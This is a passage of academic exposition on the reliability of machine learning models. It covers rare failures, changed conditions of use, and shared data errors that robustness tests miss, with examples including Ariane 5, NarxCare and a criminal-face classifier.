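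One proposed solution uses statistics to decide which factors belong in the description. Dutant and Olsson prove in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* (2013) that this either gives no definite answer or makes reliability the same as truth. Grote and colleagues describe another reply, which measures reliability only over cases similar to the present one, but over a wide enough range to show that success is not an accident. This gives the sensible answer for the 92-year-old, although someone still has to decide which patients count as similar.

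In deep learning, the process whose reliability is in question could be either the finished model M(D) or the training procedure M together with the way the developer collects data. The choice matters for verification. A hospital that buys one fixed model can estimate its reliability from fresh tests, and the estimate doesn't depend on what model different training data would have produced. If the hospital instead receives a retrained model every month, it relies on both the training procedure and the data collection. Robustness to changes in the training data is then part of reliability, because a procedure that gives some patients a different diagnosis after every update cannot be right about them every time.

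### Rare failures

Humphreys also argues that a system can have a high success rate and still be unreliable. If a face recognition system used by forensic experts identifies the wrong person once, the error may be so serious that we should stop calling the system reliable, even though its success rate has barely changed. Testing offers limited protection because even a large sample can miss errors this rare.

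Among other replies, Durán (2025) argues in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* that an error may be bad luck, such as a one-off fault in the computation. If the error recurs when the algorithm runs again under similar conditions, it is probably systematic. This test is not very informative for a trained network, because fixed weights normally give the same answer to the same input. Retraining would be more informative. If 20 models trained on different samples all misidentify the same person, the cause is probably something the samples share, whereas an error in only one model probably comes from that model's training run.

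In response to systematic errors, Durán argues that an indicator keeps its standing only until a better one undermines it. But some errors happen because an indicator is missing. NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of drug misuse, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were recorded under her name. Durán relies on community debate and cross-checking to catch such cases, and concedes that his conditions will probably not cover every serious error. Checking what the prescription records represented could have caught this error earlier.

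### Changed conditions of use

A reliable process may stop being reliable. The Ariane 5 rocket failed about 37 seconds into its first flight in 1996 because it reused software that had a long record of success on Ariane 4. The new rocket's horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the space the program had reserved.

Véliz and colleagues describe a model that learns to predict severe cancers in a district with a toxic factory. After the factory closes, the model keeps diagnosing patients there with more serious disease than they have, and some get unnecessary operations. It is hard to tell afterwards that a removed tumour would have been harmless, so Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials would reveal the overtreatment.

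Durán responds by treating reliability as conditional. A face recognition system that is reliable for uncovered faces may not be reliable for people in masks. Its users should suspend their trust while people wear masks, and can resume it when people stop wearing them or developers adapt the system. To apply this rule, users have to know which conditions the system's reliability depends on. For a trained network, that requires knowing what the training and test data covered. A hospital that did not know about the factory would have no reason to suspend its trust when the factory closed.

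### Robust and wrong

Even under unchanged conditions, a model can be robust to changes in its training data and still be wrong if all the data share an error. Suppose a taxi company has records of 1,000 rides of 1 km that each cost $3, but a faulty export program raised every recorded fare by 10%. The trained weight is 3.3, and the quote for 10 km is $33 instead of $30. Changing any ten of the recorded fares by up to $1 each would move the quote by at most 10 cents, so the model would get a good robustness certificate. It would also get a perfect score on test rides from the same export.

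The reason is simple algebra. Write each retrained model's prediction as

prediction = truth + b + e,

where b is the error that all the datasets share and e is the part that varies between them. Subtracting one model's prediction from another's removes both the truth and b. Comparing such models can therefore reveal only e, however many of them a tester trains.

Durán gives the example of a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 on over 1,850 identity photos to tell criminals from non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its accuracy fell to 48% when they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, which suggested that it had not simply memorised its examples. The high accuracy remained when they retrained every layer and changed the architecture. They announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

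Durán argues that none of this justifies believing that someone is a criminal because of their face. Ptolemy's model of the planets also made accurate predictions, although it put the Earth at the centre. The label "criminal" meant that a person had been convicted or was wanted, which is not the same as having committed a crime. If police were more likely to suspect people with certain features, new photos labelled the same way would contain the same bias, and a network trained on them would probably reproduce it.

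Correcting individual records does not always help. Even if every record of an asthma patient's recovery in the pneumonia data were true, the model would still mislead a doctor about which patients can safely go home.

Robustness tests can expose a shared error if someone suspects it and includes it in the perturbation model. If T(D) allows for all the taxi fares being up to 10% too high, the quote ranges from $30 to $33 and the certificate for a 10-cent tolerance fails. Finding out which end of the range is right requires evidence from outside the dataset, such as a few paper receipts.
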